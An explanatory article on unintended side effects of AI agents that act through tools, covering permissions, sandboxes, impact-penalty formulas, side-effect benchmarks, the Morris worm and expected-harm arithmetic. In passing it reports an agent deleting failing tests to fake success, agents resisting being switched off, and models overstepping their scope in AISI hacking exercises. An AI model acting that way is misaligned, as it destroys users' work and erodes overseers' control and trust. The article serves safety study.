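# Unintended side effects of AI agents that can act through tools

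## What is an AI agent, and what can its tools change?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or someone stops it. A language model by itself only produces text. Other software connects it to tools, which are ordinary programs that let it use that text to search a disk, edit a document, query a database, spend money or send an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both started as programming assistants, and people now use them for many other tasks.

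An AI agent that can delete files can delete the wrong one. The file is lost whether the agent misread an instruction, got a file name wrong or acted maliciously. This is the basis for an argument in AI safety that access to tools is dangerous whatever the system values. How far the argument applies depends on details such as which account the agent runs under and whether anyone kept a backup.

### One task, call by call

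Suppose a user opens an agent in the folder of an old project and types "tidy this up". The surrounding software sends the model that request, together with a list of the tools it may use. The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The model itself never touches the disk. The surrounding software reads the call, checks it against its settings, runs it, and adds the output to the text that the model receives for its next step. The whole job might take six calls:

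1. List the folder. The result is 40 file names, among them 18 screenshots, a report, and two spreadsheets called "budget" and "budget_final".
2. Compare the two spreadsheets. They turn out to be identical.
3. Create a folder called "images".
4. Move the 18 screenshots into it.
5. Delete "budget".
6. List the folder again, as a check.

The model then writes the user a short message saying that the folder is tidy. That reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

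These changes may have caused problems that this record doesn't show. If the report loads its pictures from their old location, it now has gaps where the pictures were, which the agent could have discovered by opening it. If a colleague's script opens "budget" by name every Friday, it will fail the next time it runs, and the agent could not have found out about the script from anything in the folder.

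The user supplied only a goal, and the model worked out those six steps as it went, basing each call on the results of the calls before it. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a much slower version of the same loop, in which an agent orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for delivery. The supplier may raise the price after the order has gone in, so information the agent read at an early step may be false by a later one.

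### Permissions, credentials, processes and sandboxes

Whether the fifth call really deletes anything depends on permissions, meaning what the surrounding software allows the agent's tool calls to read or change. Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch that off, and with practice many do. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let everything through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. (The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped watching.)

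Besides the approval prompt, the operating system limits what an agent can change. It gives each running program, or process, the rights of the account it runs under. On a personal computer, that account is often the user's own, so an agent tidying a project folder can also change the family photographs unless something else restricts its access.

Remote services instead check a credential, such as a password, key or token, that lets whoever holds it act on the system. A cloud provider that receives a valid key can't easily tell whether it came from the key's owner or from a program that found it in a settings file, where developers often keep keys. So a program with permission to read a folder can gain the power to shut down a remote server, which most people don't intend when they give a program access to files.

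A sandbox is an environment meant to keep a program's effects away from everything outside it. It is often a virtual machine or a container, with its own disk and with network access blocked or filtered. If the agent deletes the wrong file there, the user can discard the sandbox and start a new one. A sandbox with an open internet connection and a live database credential protects the user's laptop but not the database. Security engineers prefer to limit access from the start by following least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs.

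### Reading and changing

A system's state is everything it currently holds, such as its files, records, settings and running programs. In the folder example, creating, moving and deleting changed the state, but listing and comparing did not.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, divide tools more finely, into four kinds:

| Kind | What a call does | Example |
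|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Working out the date of next Friday |
| Read | Looks at state without changing it | Listing emails |
| Write | Changes state in a way that someone can correct later | Moving a calendar event |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, paying for an order |

Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because they judge an action by its consequences and the recipients have read the message. They also mark whether repeating a call does extra damage. For example, sending an invoice twice sends two invoices, but moving a meeting to Tuesday twice has the same effect as moving it once.

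This scheme suits calendars and mailboxes, where each tool does one thing. It works less well for the command line, the tool coding agents use most, which can list a folder or erase it depending on what the agent types. Even a narrow tool can change category with the circumstances. For example, moving a file is easy to correct unless the move overwrites another file. Kovalenko and Redchych themselves cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that such labels are common but too coarse to show what a call does.

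Still, whether a step changes anything outside the agent matters more than how many steps the agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses as its running example an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Irreversible changes seem to be rare in real use too. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls customers make through its programming interface are irreversible, or 8,000 in every million. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls one at a time and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

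### What four common abilities can alter

Agents can now be given a very wide range of tools. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulated a software company and gave agents more than 18,000 tools, covering nearly every operation in it. Almost 17,000 of these were for Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, including tools that create and delete machines. Four abilities recur across most agents, and each can alter things even when the agent uses it exactly as intended.

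Scanning a network can disrupt the machines on it, even when the purpose is only to collect information. The scanning program sends small messages to many addresses and notes which ones answer, usually because someone wants a list of the office's machines or of servers that need an update. Each machine has to handle the probes it receives. An ordinary office network has room for 254 machines, each with 65,535 numbered ports where a service might be listening, so a complete scan takes more than 16 million probes, which can slow a weak network down. A scan also looks the same as the start of an attack, so a firewall may cut off the computer that sent it, and a security team may spend hours investigating. Some old industrial controllers freeze when they receive unexpected traffic, and some printers print whatever arrives on a certain port, so a probe can make them print pages of gibberish. If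 someone mistypes the address range, the scan can cause these problems on machines that belong to somebody else.

Writing files is the most ordinary of the four abilities, and probably the one that destroys the most of users' work. An agent can overwrite the only copy of a file. Command-line tools generally overwrite and delete without a confirmation prompt, and the files they delete do not go to the recycle bin. Version control software, which programmers use to record successive versions of their files, can restore only what someone had recorded. If the folder synchronises with other computers, the mistake soon reaches them too. Some files also contain instructions for other programs. A changed line in a settings file may have no effect until the server next restarts, perhaps weeks later, and by then nobody connects the failure with the agent.

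When an agent starts another program, the new process usually inherits the agent's permissions. On common operating systems, it runs under the same account and receives a copy of the same environment variables, which are named settings that often include credentials. Any programs it starts inherit these in turn. This makes approving a command harder than it seems, because a user who approves "run the tests" allows the tests to do anything the account can do. For example, many test suites begin by emptying a database so that they start from a known condition. This is good practice on a test copy, but it erases live data if the settings point to the live database. A program can also keep using memory or adding to a cloud bill after the agent that started it has stopped.

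When an agent sends a message, the message leaves the system. Some mail programs hold a message back for a few seconds, and some chat services let the sender delete one, but neither helps once a person has read the message and acted on it. Sending a correction doesn't undo the first message either. A mistake as small as choosing the wrong tool can send a message to the wrong people. In the company that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues simulated, the tool that messages one person has nearly the same name as the tool that messages a whole room. If a connection drops while an agent is sending a message, the agent may not know whether it went out, and trying again may deliver it twice.

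### Capability and alignment

Discussions of such errors often distinguish capability from alignment. Capability is which tasks a system can complete and how reliably. Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its users and developers intend, within the limits they would set. An agent that misreads the comparison and deletes a spreadsheet that was not a duplicate has shown a failure of capability. If it had found a note saying "do not delete, Friday script needs this" and deleted the file anyway to make the folder look neater, the same loss would have been a failure of alignment.

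Neither word describes what an agent is permitted to do. A clumsy agent with full access can delete a spreadsheet that a very capable agent with read-only access cannot. In real incidents, the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart, because observers have a record of what the agent did but must infer what it was trying to do.

### How long agents work alone, and at what

The most quoted measure of AI agents' capability is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts the best models at about a human work week, with the figure doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The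 time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google record internally. OpenAI's figures do look more modest, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This gap matters less for side effects, because an agent that fails at a task has still made tool calls along the way.

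Most stretches of unattended work are short. In Claude Code, the median turn, from the user's request until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, and Anthropic found that only one turn in a thousand ran past roughly 45 minutes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer daily totals among heavy users of Codex. On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because they run several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, roughly two thirds of users never ran more than one at a time.

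Agents also vary in how well they keep to a time limit. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to several days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the target by a factor of 1.2, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. If asked to work for one hour, Fable 5.1 could stop after about twenty minutes or continue for nearly three hours.

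Software is still the main use of agents, making up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each made up a few percent at most. But people in recruiting, sales and legal roles at OpenAI now use Codex too, and users are handing over longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate that, among individual users outside the company, the share who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

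Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of tool calls. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for the most complex.

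## What counts as an unintended side effect?

A side effect is a change that an agent makes to the world and that the task neither required nor authorised. In the folder example, moving the screenshots was part of the job, but any gaps this left in the report were side effects. "Unintended" means that the people who set the task did not intend the change. The agent may have chosen the harmful step deliberately because it misjudged what the job involved.

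The idea is older than language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists side effects among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper's example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and its objective doesn't include the vase.

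The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can think of every such harm in advance. A task usually calls for only a few changes, and almost everything else should stay as it is. This is close to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Anyone who describes an action's effects in logic must also find a way to express everything the action doesn't change.

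Amodei and colleagues also argued that side effects are more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

### Measuring change without a list

If designers can't list the vases, they could instead penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

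$$r - \beta \cdot d(s; s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state of the world, and $s'$ is a baseline state to compare it with, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far $s$ deviates from $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. With a suitable $\beta$, a robot cook still breaks eggs, because the reward for an omelette is much larger than the penalty. The box-moving robot walks around the vase, because taking the shortcut would add very little reward.

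The difficult part is choosing $d$. One simple choice is to check whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. This treats all irreversible changes alike, so breaking a hundred vases costs the same as breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

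$S$ is the set of all possible states, and $|S|$ is the number of states. $R(s; x)$ is the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. A finer version gives a lower score to states that take more steps to reach. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

A room with two vases has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From "both intact", the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken the first vase, it can reach only the current state and "both broken". It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both vases, only one state remains and the penalty is 0.75.

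Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is the task's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of reward, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$.

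Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the window, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the robot waits, it could earn 6 on the first and 4 on the second. If it walks through the vase, it could earn 0 and 5, because the vase is gone but the window is closer. The changes add up to 6 + 1 = 7 and the denominator is 6 + 4 = 10, so the robot's reward falls by 0.5 × 7/10 = 0.35.

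The designer doesn't need to choose the auxiliary goals well. In small simulated grids, Turner and colleagues picked them at random, and five were enough to make the agent careful. Most goals become harder to reach when something breaks, so a few random ones can substitute for the goal the designer forgot to specify.

The formula counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a measure of losses alone would not capture this. Amodei and colleagues had a similar concern about a robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, where it has damaged nothing yet but could easily do so.

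### Where the measures go wrong

Both measures depend on the baseline, and each obvious choice of baseline gives the agent a bad incentive.

If the baseline is the world as the agent found it, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's task did not involve the dish, but agents with either penalty learned to take it off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten the dish. A file-tidying agent trained this way might undo a colleague's edits because they were not in the files when the agent started.

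If side effects are measured against what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent no longer has an incentive to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its task. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have carried it over the edge. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on.

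Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalized only once for the rescue, so it gains nothing by reversing it. But this also removes the incentive to undo harmful actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open.

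The agent should close the door again but not undo its rescue of the vase, because rescuing the vase was the task and opening the door was only a means to it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that no existing baseline could distinguish these two effects. They also pointed out that doing nothing is not always safe, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will crash. Measuring damage against that crash also distorts the result, because spilling coffee in the car hardly counts as damage by comparison.

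Even with a good baseline, the size of a change is a poor guide to how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for every kilogram of waste. The controller picks the reaction that produces the least waste, which may be the one that produces the most poison. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because a large enough penalty makes the controller shut the plant down. To fix this, someone has to specify which changes matter, which the measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

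The experiments also took place in very simple worlds. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical for anything more complex than a small grid. A disk with a few thousand files has far more states than any computer could list.

### Definitions for agents with tools

Language models are trained on text that contains a great deal about what people don't want broken, so an agent built on one can infer many limits that nobody wrote down. Recent definitions therefore depend less on how much the agent changed and more on whether the user wanted or allowed the change.

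Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied agents that operate a computer much as a person does, through its screen. They count behaviour as unintended only if it meets four conditions:

1. It departs from what the user wanted, as far as one can infer this from the instruction.
2. It arises from harmless input. The user has no bad purpose, and nobody has planted instructions in the material that the agent reads.
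3. It is unsafe. It exposes, corrupts or cuts off access to data or systems, or it takes control away from the user.
4. It is not a general mistake. The agent worked towards the harmful result through coordinated steps, instead of just slipping.

In their main example, a user asks for a new account with restricted rights on a computer that people log in to remotely. The agent creates the account, but it also turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to break into. The agent made this change on purpose because it took the change to be part of the task.

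The fourth condition is the most debatable. It excludes slips, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save", on the grounds that they will become rarer as agents improve. That makes sense for researchers studying failures that better skills won't fix, but the user still loses the file, so a definition meant to cover the danger of tool access itself has to include slips. Whether slips really differ from those other failures is disputed. The condition is also hard to apply. Jones and colleagues rely on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and they acknowledge that this text may not reflect what produced the action.

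A simpler test is authorisation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers specify in advance which changes the user has authorised. They call anything beyond these collateral damage:

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{explicit} \cup A_{implicit})$$

$\tau$ is the record of one run, and $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes the agent made during it. $A_{explicit}$ contains the changes the user authorised, and $A_{implicit}$ adds a few bookkeeping changes that come with them. The backslash means "leaving out". Suppose the user writes "Reply to the customer outage email". The agent sends the reply and also adds a comment to a linked internal ticket. $W$ contains the reply and the comment, but $A_{explicit}$ contains only the reply, so the comment is collateral damage.

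Some requests authorise no action until the user clarifies them. If the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and two emails fit, $A_{explicit}$ is empty because the agent should ask which one the user means. Forwarding either email before asking counts as a violation, even if the guess is right.

This approach lists what may change, because a list of everything that may not change would be endless. It works when a task allows only one or two changes. For a request like "tidy this up", nobody could write the list beforehand, so someone has to judge afterwards what the user had implied.

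People mostly agree on such judgements, at least for simple office tasks. Three outside annotators reviewed a sample of changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority matched the benchmark's verdict on 72. They reached no majority on some others.

Authorisation also doesn't measure harm. An unnecessary comment on a ticket and an email to the wrong customer each count as one violation, although SABench records which changes are visible to outsiders. Relative reachability measures what an agent has destroyed, but not whether anyone allowed it. It seems best to use authorisation to decide whether something is a side effect, and to judge its seriousness separately by what was lost, who lost it and whether anyone can restore it.

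### Failures that look similar

Task failure means that the agent did not do what the user asked, which can happen without affecting anything else. An agent can also complete the task and still do damage, which Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) call harmful success in *VeriHarm-Bench*. They detect it by running two separate tests on the result, one for the task and one for a particular harm. In one of their examples, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent's script appends the text and then empties the source file, which meets the request but destroys the contents of a file that the user never asked it to change.

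In misuse, a person wants the harm, so the harmful change is the task itself, not a side effect. Attacks through instructions hidden in a web page or an email are similar, except that an outsider wants the harm. Even a user with good intentions can authorise changes to their own files but not to a neighbour's server. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harms to people outside a transaction. If everyone affected likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it.

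People most often confuse side effects with reward hacking, partly because both can come from an incomplete objective. A reward-hacking agent gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. In the vase example, by contrast, the robot does move the box but damages something else. One action can be both reward hacking and a side effect. If an agent told to make all the tests pass deletes the ones that fail, it has faked the result and destroyed somebody's work.

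Sabotage is different because a saboteur wants the damage, whereas an agent that causes a side effect would have achieved its goal just as well without the damage. An agent can cause side effects without any bad purpose. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces, kept cleaning and smeared them around the house. Its objective was a clean floor, which the owner wanted too, but the robot had no way to represent that kind of dirt.

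### Hard cases

A change can be a side effect even if the user would have accepted it. Suppose an agent runs out of disk space while building a program and deletes 30 gigabytes of old downloads to make room. The user finds out later and doesn't mind. If the task required the deletion, it was more like a necessary step than a side effect, though the agent could still have asked first. If there was another way, such as building on a second disk, the deletion was a side effect, and the user's later approval shows only that it was harmless.

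It is more useful to judge an action by what the instruction implied at the time than by how the user reacts. If the reaction decided, the same deletion would be a side effect for one user and not for another, and the agent could not know which when it acted. Creating temporary files during a build is not an unintended side effect by this standard, because anyone who asks for a build expects them, but clearing out someone's downloads is. The standard also allows for good side effects. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing something else, a discovery that a general penalty on change would discourage.

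*Harm by omission.* An agent tidying a folder notices that the server's disk will be full by midnight but doesn't mention it, and the server crashes. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues don't count such harm as a side effect, because it would have happened anyway and so the agent did not cause it. SABench also excludes it, because it covers only changes that the agent made. Counting such harm would make an agent responsible for everything it failed to prevent and would encourage it to interfere well beyond its task, though excluding it may seem too lenient.

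The exclusion has limits. If the agent switches off the nightly backup to speed up a database transfer and never switches it back on, the lost backups are a side effect. The user may have accepted a pause in the backups, but not a permanent stop. As with the open door, the harm comes from something the agent did and then left unfinished. And if the agent's job was to keep the server running, saying nothing about the disk was simply a failure at the task.

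Users sometimes approve a harmful step without reading it. Kovalenko and Redchych require an agent to propose each destructive call and wait for the user to confirm it. Under their rule, a confirmed deletion is safe even if the user clicked carelessly. This is reasonable when the prompt describes the effect, as in "Delete the event 'Budget review'?" A user who agrees to that has authorised the deletion, so any mistake is the user's.

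Many approval prompts show only a command, so someone who approves "run the tests" has agreed to run them, but not to empty the live database in the process. Users who turn the prompts off have agreed to even less, because they have widened the agent's permissions without changing the task they gave it.

The worst case is an approval prompt that discloses the harm where hardly anyone would see it, such as a deletion on line 31 of a 40-line script. If approving such a prompt counted as authorising the deletion, a developer could reduce the number of recorded side effects just by making prompts longer. It makes more sense to treat an effect as authorised only if a reasonably attentive user would have understood it from the prompt, even though this brings back the kind of human judgement that SABench's fixed lists were designed to avoid.

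## Does the risk depend on what the system values?

An agent's values affect which actions it chooses, but not what an action does once the agent has taken it. The argument that tool access is dangerous whatever a system values builds on this, and it has four premises:

1. A tool call takes effect according to what it does, not why the agent made it.
2. An agent with incomplete instructions and incomplete information will sometimes act wrongly.
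3. Some effects are irreversible, or reach other people before anyone can step in.
4. Nobody can yet show that an agent's error rate is low enough for the access it has.

A tool call has the same effect whatever the agent's motives. A database, for example, runs any valid command from an account with the right permissions. Motives can matter before the call runs, if a person or a monitoring program reads the agent's chain of thought and blocks calls that look malicious. This does little to prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that has misread its instructions will give an innocent reason for what it is about to do.

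Some error is unavoidable because no instruction can list every limit, and Jones and colleagues add that trying to would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language. Even with complete instructions, an agent would not know some relevant facts, such as the colleague's Friday script in the folder example. The premise requires only that agents sometimes err, however rarely.

Irreversible tool calls seem to be rare, but some effects that are reversible in principle spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. For example, a wrong price on a shop's website can bring in hundreds of orders before anyone notices.

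The argument depends most on the last premise. The other three are also true of human employees, and companies still give employees access. Employers know roughly how often people make mistakes in a given job, and people work slowly enough for colleagues to catch many of those mistakes. The last premise is also the most likely to stop being true, as tests improve and records of ordinary use grow longer. Whether it is true also depends on what the agent can access, because an error rate that is fine for an agent that drafts emails may be far too high for one that sends payments.

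### Three conclusions from the same premises

People use this argument to support three conclusions, which differ a lot in strength:

- *Values are irrelevant.* Two agents with the same access are equally dangerous, whatever each of them cares about.
- *Good values are not sufficient.* An agent that sincerely wants to help can still do serious harm.
- *Access is risky while values are unknown.* Until someone has good evidence of what an agent will try to do, giving it powerful tools is a gamble.

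These views also lead to different policies. If values were irrelevant, training an agent to care about people's property would do nothing to prevent side effects, and developers should spend all their effort on permissions and backups. If good values are merely insufficient, developers need both the training and the safeguards. If the problem is that developers don't know an agent's values, research that reveals them would justify giving agents more access.

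### Expected harm

A simple formula helps to show where values come in:

$$E[H] = N \times p \times c$$

$E[H]$ is the expected harm, $N$ is the number of actions, $p$ is the probability that an action causes harm, and $c$ is the average severity of that harm.

Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls a day that change something. One in 10,000 of these goes wrong, and the average mistake costs $200. The expected harm is 500 × 0.0001 × $200 = $10 a day. The agent makes about one mistake every 20 days, which its user may find quite tolerable. If more people start using the same agent, the error rate stays the same but the totals grow:

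| Agents | Changes per day | Expected mistakes per day | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.05 | $10 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 500 | $100,000 |

The benefits presumably grow in proportion too, so a larger total is not in itself a reason to stop. It matters more that rare, very expensive mistakes happen more often. An average of $200 per mistake could mean that nearly every mistake costs about $100 and one in 10,000 costs $1 million. A single agent would then cause a million-dollar loss about once in 550 years, so its user could reasonably ignore the possibility. With 10,000 agents, such a loss would happen about every 20 days.

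This calculation doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, and with copies of one model they probably aren't. If an update changes a common settings file in a way that the model misreads, thousands of copies may make the same mistake on the same morning. This clustering doesn't itself change the long-run average, but it may raise $c$ because the people who normally repair the damage can't keep up when it comes all at once.

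The formula also shows that the acceptable error rate depends on what the agent can access. Suppose the user is still willing to lose $10 a day, but a mistake now destroys a database worth $2 million. The error rate would have to fall from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, which is far too low for ordinary testing to confirm.

Values affect both $p$ and $c$. An agent that cares about avoiding damage may make fewer harmful calls, and it may report a mistake early enough for someone to limit the damage.

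### The Morris worm

Software with no values caused widespread damage as early as 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor security was on computer networks. He designed the worm to use little computing time and be hard to notice, so copies could not be allowed to pile up on any one machine. To prevent this, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy before copying itself there.

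Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes" when it checked for an existing copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He expected few repeat visits but had badly underestimated the number. Shutting a machine down removed the worm, and this typically happened every week or two. If a machine answered "yes" seven times a day, it would gain one extra copy a day, or about 7 to 14 before a shutdown. If it answered 700 times a day, it would gain 100 copies a day, and each would probe other machines.

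He released the worm on the evening of 2 November and soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had planned. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late.

GAO (1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office, found that the worm reached thousands of the network's roughly 60,000 computers by early the next morning. The often repeated figure of 6,000 infected machines came from applying an estimate of MIT's infection rate, 10%, to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected, at a total cost of $100,000 to $10 million. Two large government laboratories estimated their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time.

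The worm destroyed no files, and most sites had removed it within two days. Experts GAO consulted said a slightly modified version could have erased files on every machine it infected.

This case fits the argument well in some respects. One badly chosen number caused the damage, and the worm had no motives, good or bad. A correction existed within hours, but it could not spread fast enough to prevent the damage. Nobody had tested the program under realistic conditions. Michael Rabin, a computer scientist whose work on randomised methods had inspired the one-in-seven rule, later said that Morris should have tried it on a simulator first.

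The Morris worm is a weaker precedent for an agent that someone has asked to tidy a folder. Morris built the worm to break into other people's computers, guess passwords and hide. It also increased its $N$ by copying itself, which few agents have any reason to do. The worm caused harm without having bad values, but values may still make a difference. A system that cared about the machines it ran on, and could notice that they were slowing down, might have stopped.

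### Accident, misuse and structure

Morris meant to break into computers but not to crash them. The law punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss. On appeal, Morris argued that the government also had to prove that he intended the loss. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access.

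Writers on AI risk often make a similar division between misuse, in which a person uses a system unethically or maliciously, and accidents, in which the system behaves in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division directs attention to the last person or machine in a long chain of causes. It proposes adding a structural perspective, which also considers the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely.

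Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors while the new chief executive was reportedly considering whether to cut the project.

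The worm's break-ins were misuse and its runaway copying was an accident, but the network's structure made both worse. GAO found that no organisation was responsible for security across the whole network, and that many sites put convenience before safety, for example by letting users move between trusted machines without a password.

Side effects are mostly accidents in this scheme, since neither the user nor an outsider wants the harm. But structural pressures such as competition influence how much access agents get. If a company's competitors let agents work without approval prompts, the company has a reason to do the same, even if its engineers would prefer to keep the prompts.

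The word "accident" can also hide negligence. If a company deploys 10,000 agents knowing that they will make about 500 mistakes a day, it expects that total even if each one is a surprise. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone when a product is involved, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

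### An agent that cares about harm

One objection to this argument is that an agent with good values would behave differently. Before deleting the file "budget", it would search for scripts that mention it. It might move the file to a holding folder instead, or ask the user. If something unexpected happened halfway through, it would stop and report it. Two agents with identical permissions could therefore have very different error rates.

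In practice, models differ in how often they act outside the intended scope. In hacking exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with seven models, 17 of the 19 such actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one such run among the other models' 79.

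An agent's values affect the risk because they influence which actions it chooses, even though the effect of a given action doesn't depend on them. An agent that wants to do damage and has the credential for a live database needs only one call to do it, and it can choose the worst possible moment and conceal what it did. Engineers should still build safeguards that work whatever the agent's motives are. AISI (2026) draws the same lesson for test environments in an analysis of its own incident, saying that they must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

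Despite this objection, good values are still not sufficient. Suppose caring about harm prevents 95% of an agent's mistakes, cutting its error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 200,000. The 10,000 agents in the table would then make 25 mistakes a day instead of 500, and cause a million-dollar loss every 400 days instead of every 20. This is a large improvement, but running 20 times as many agents would cancel it.

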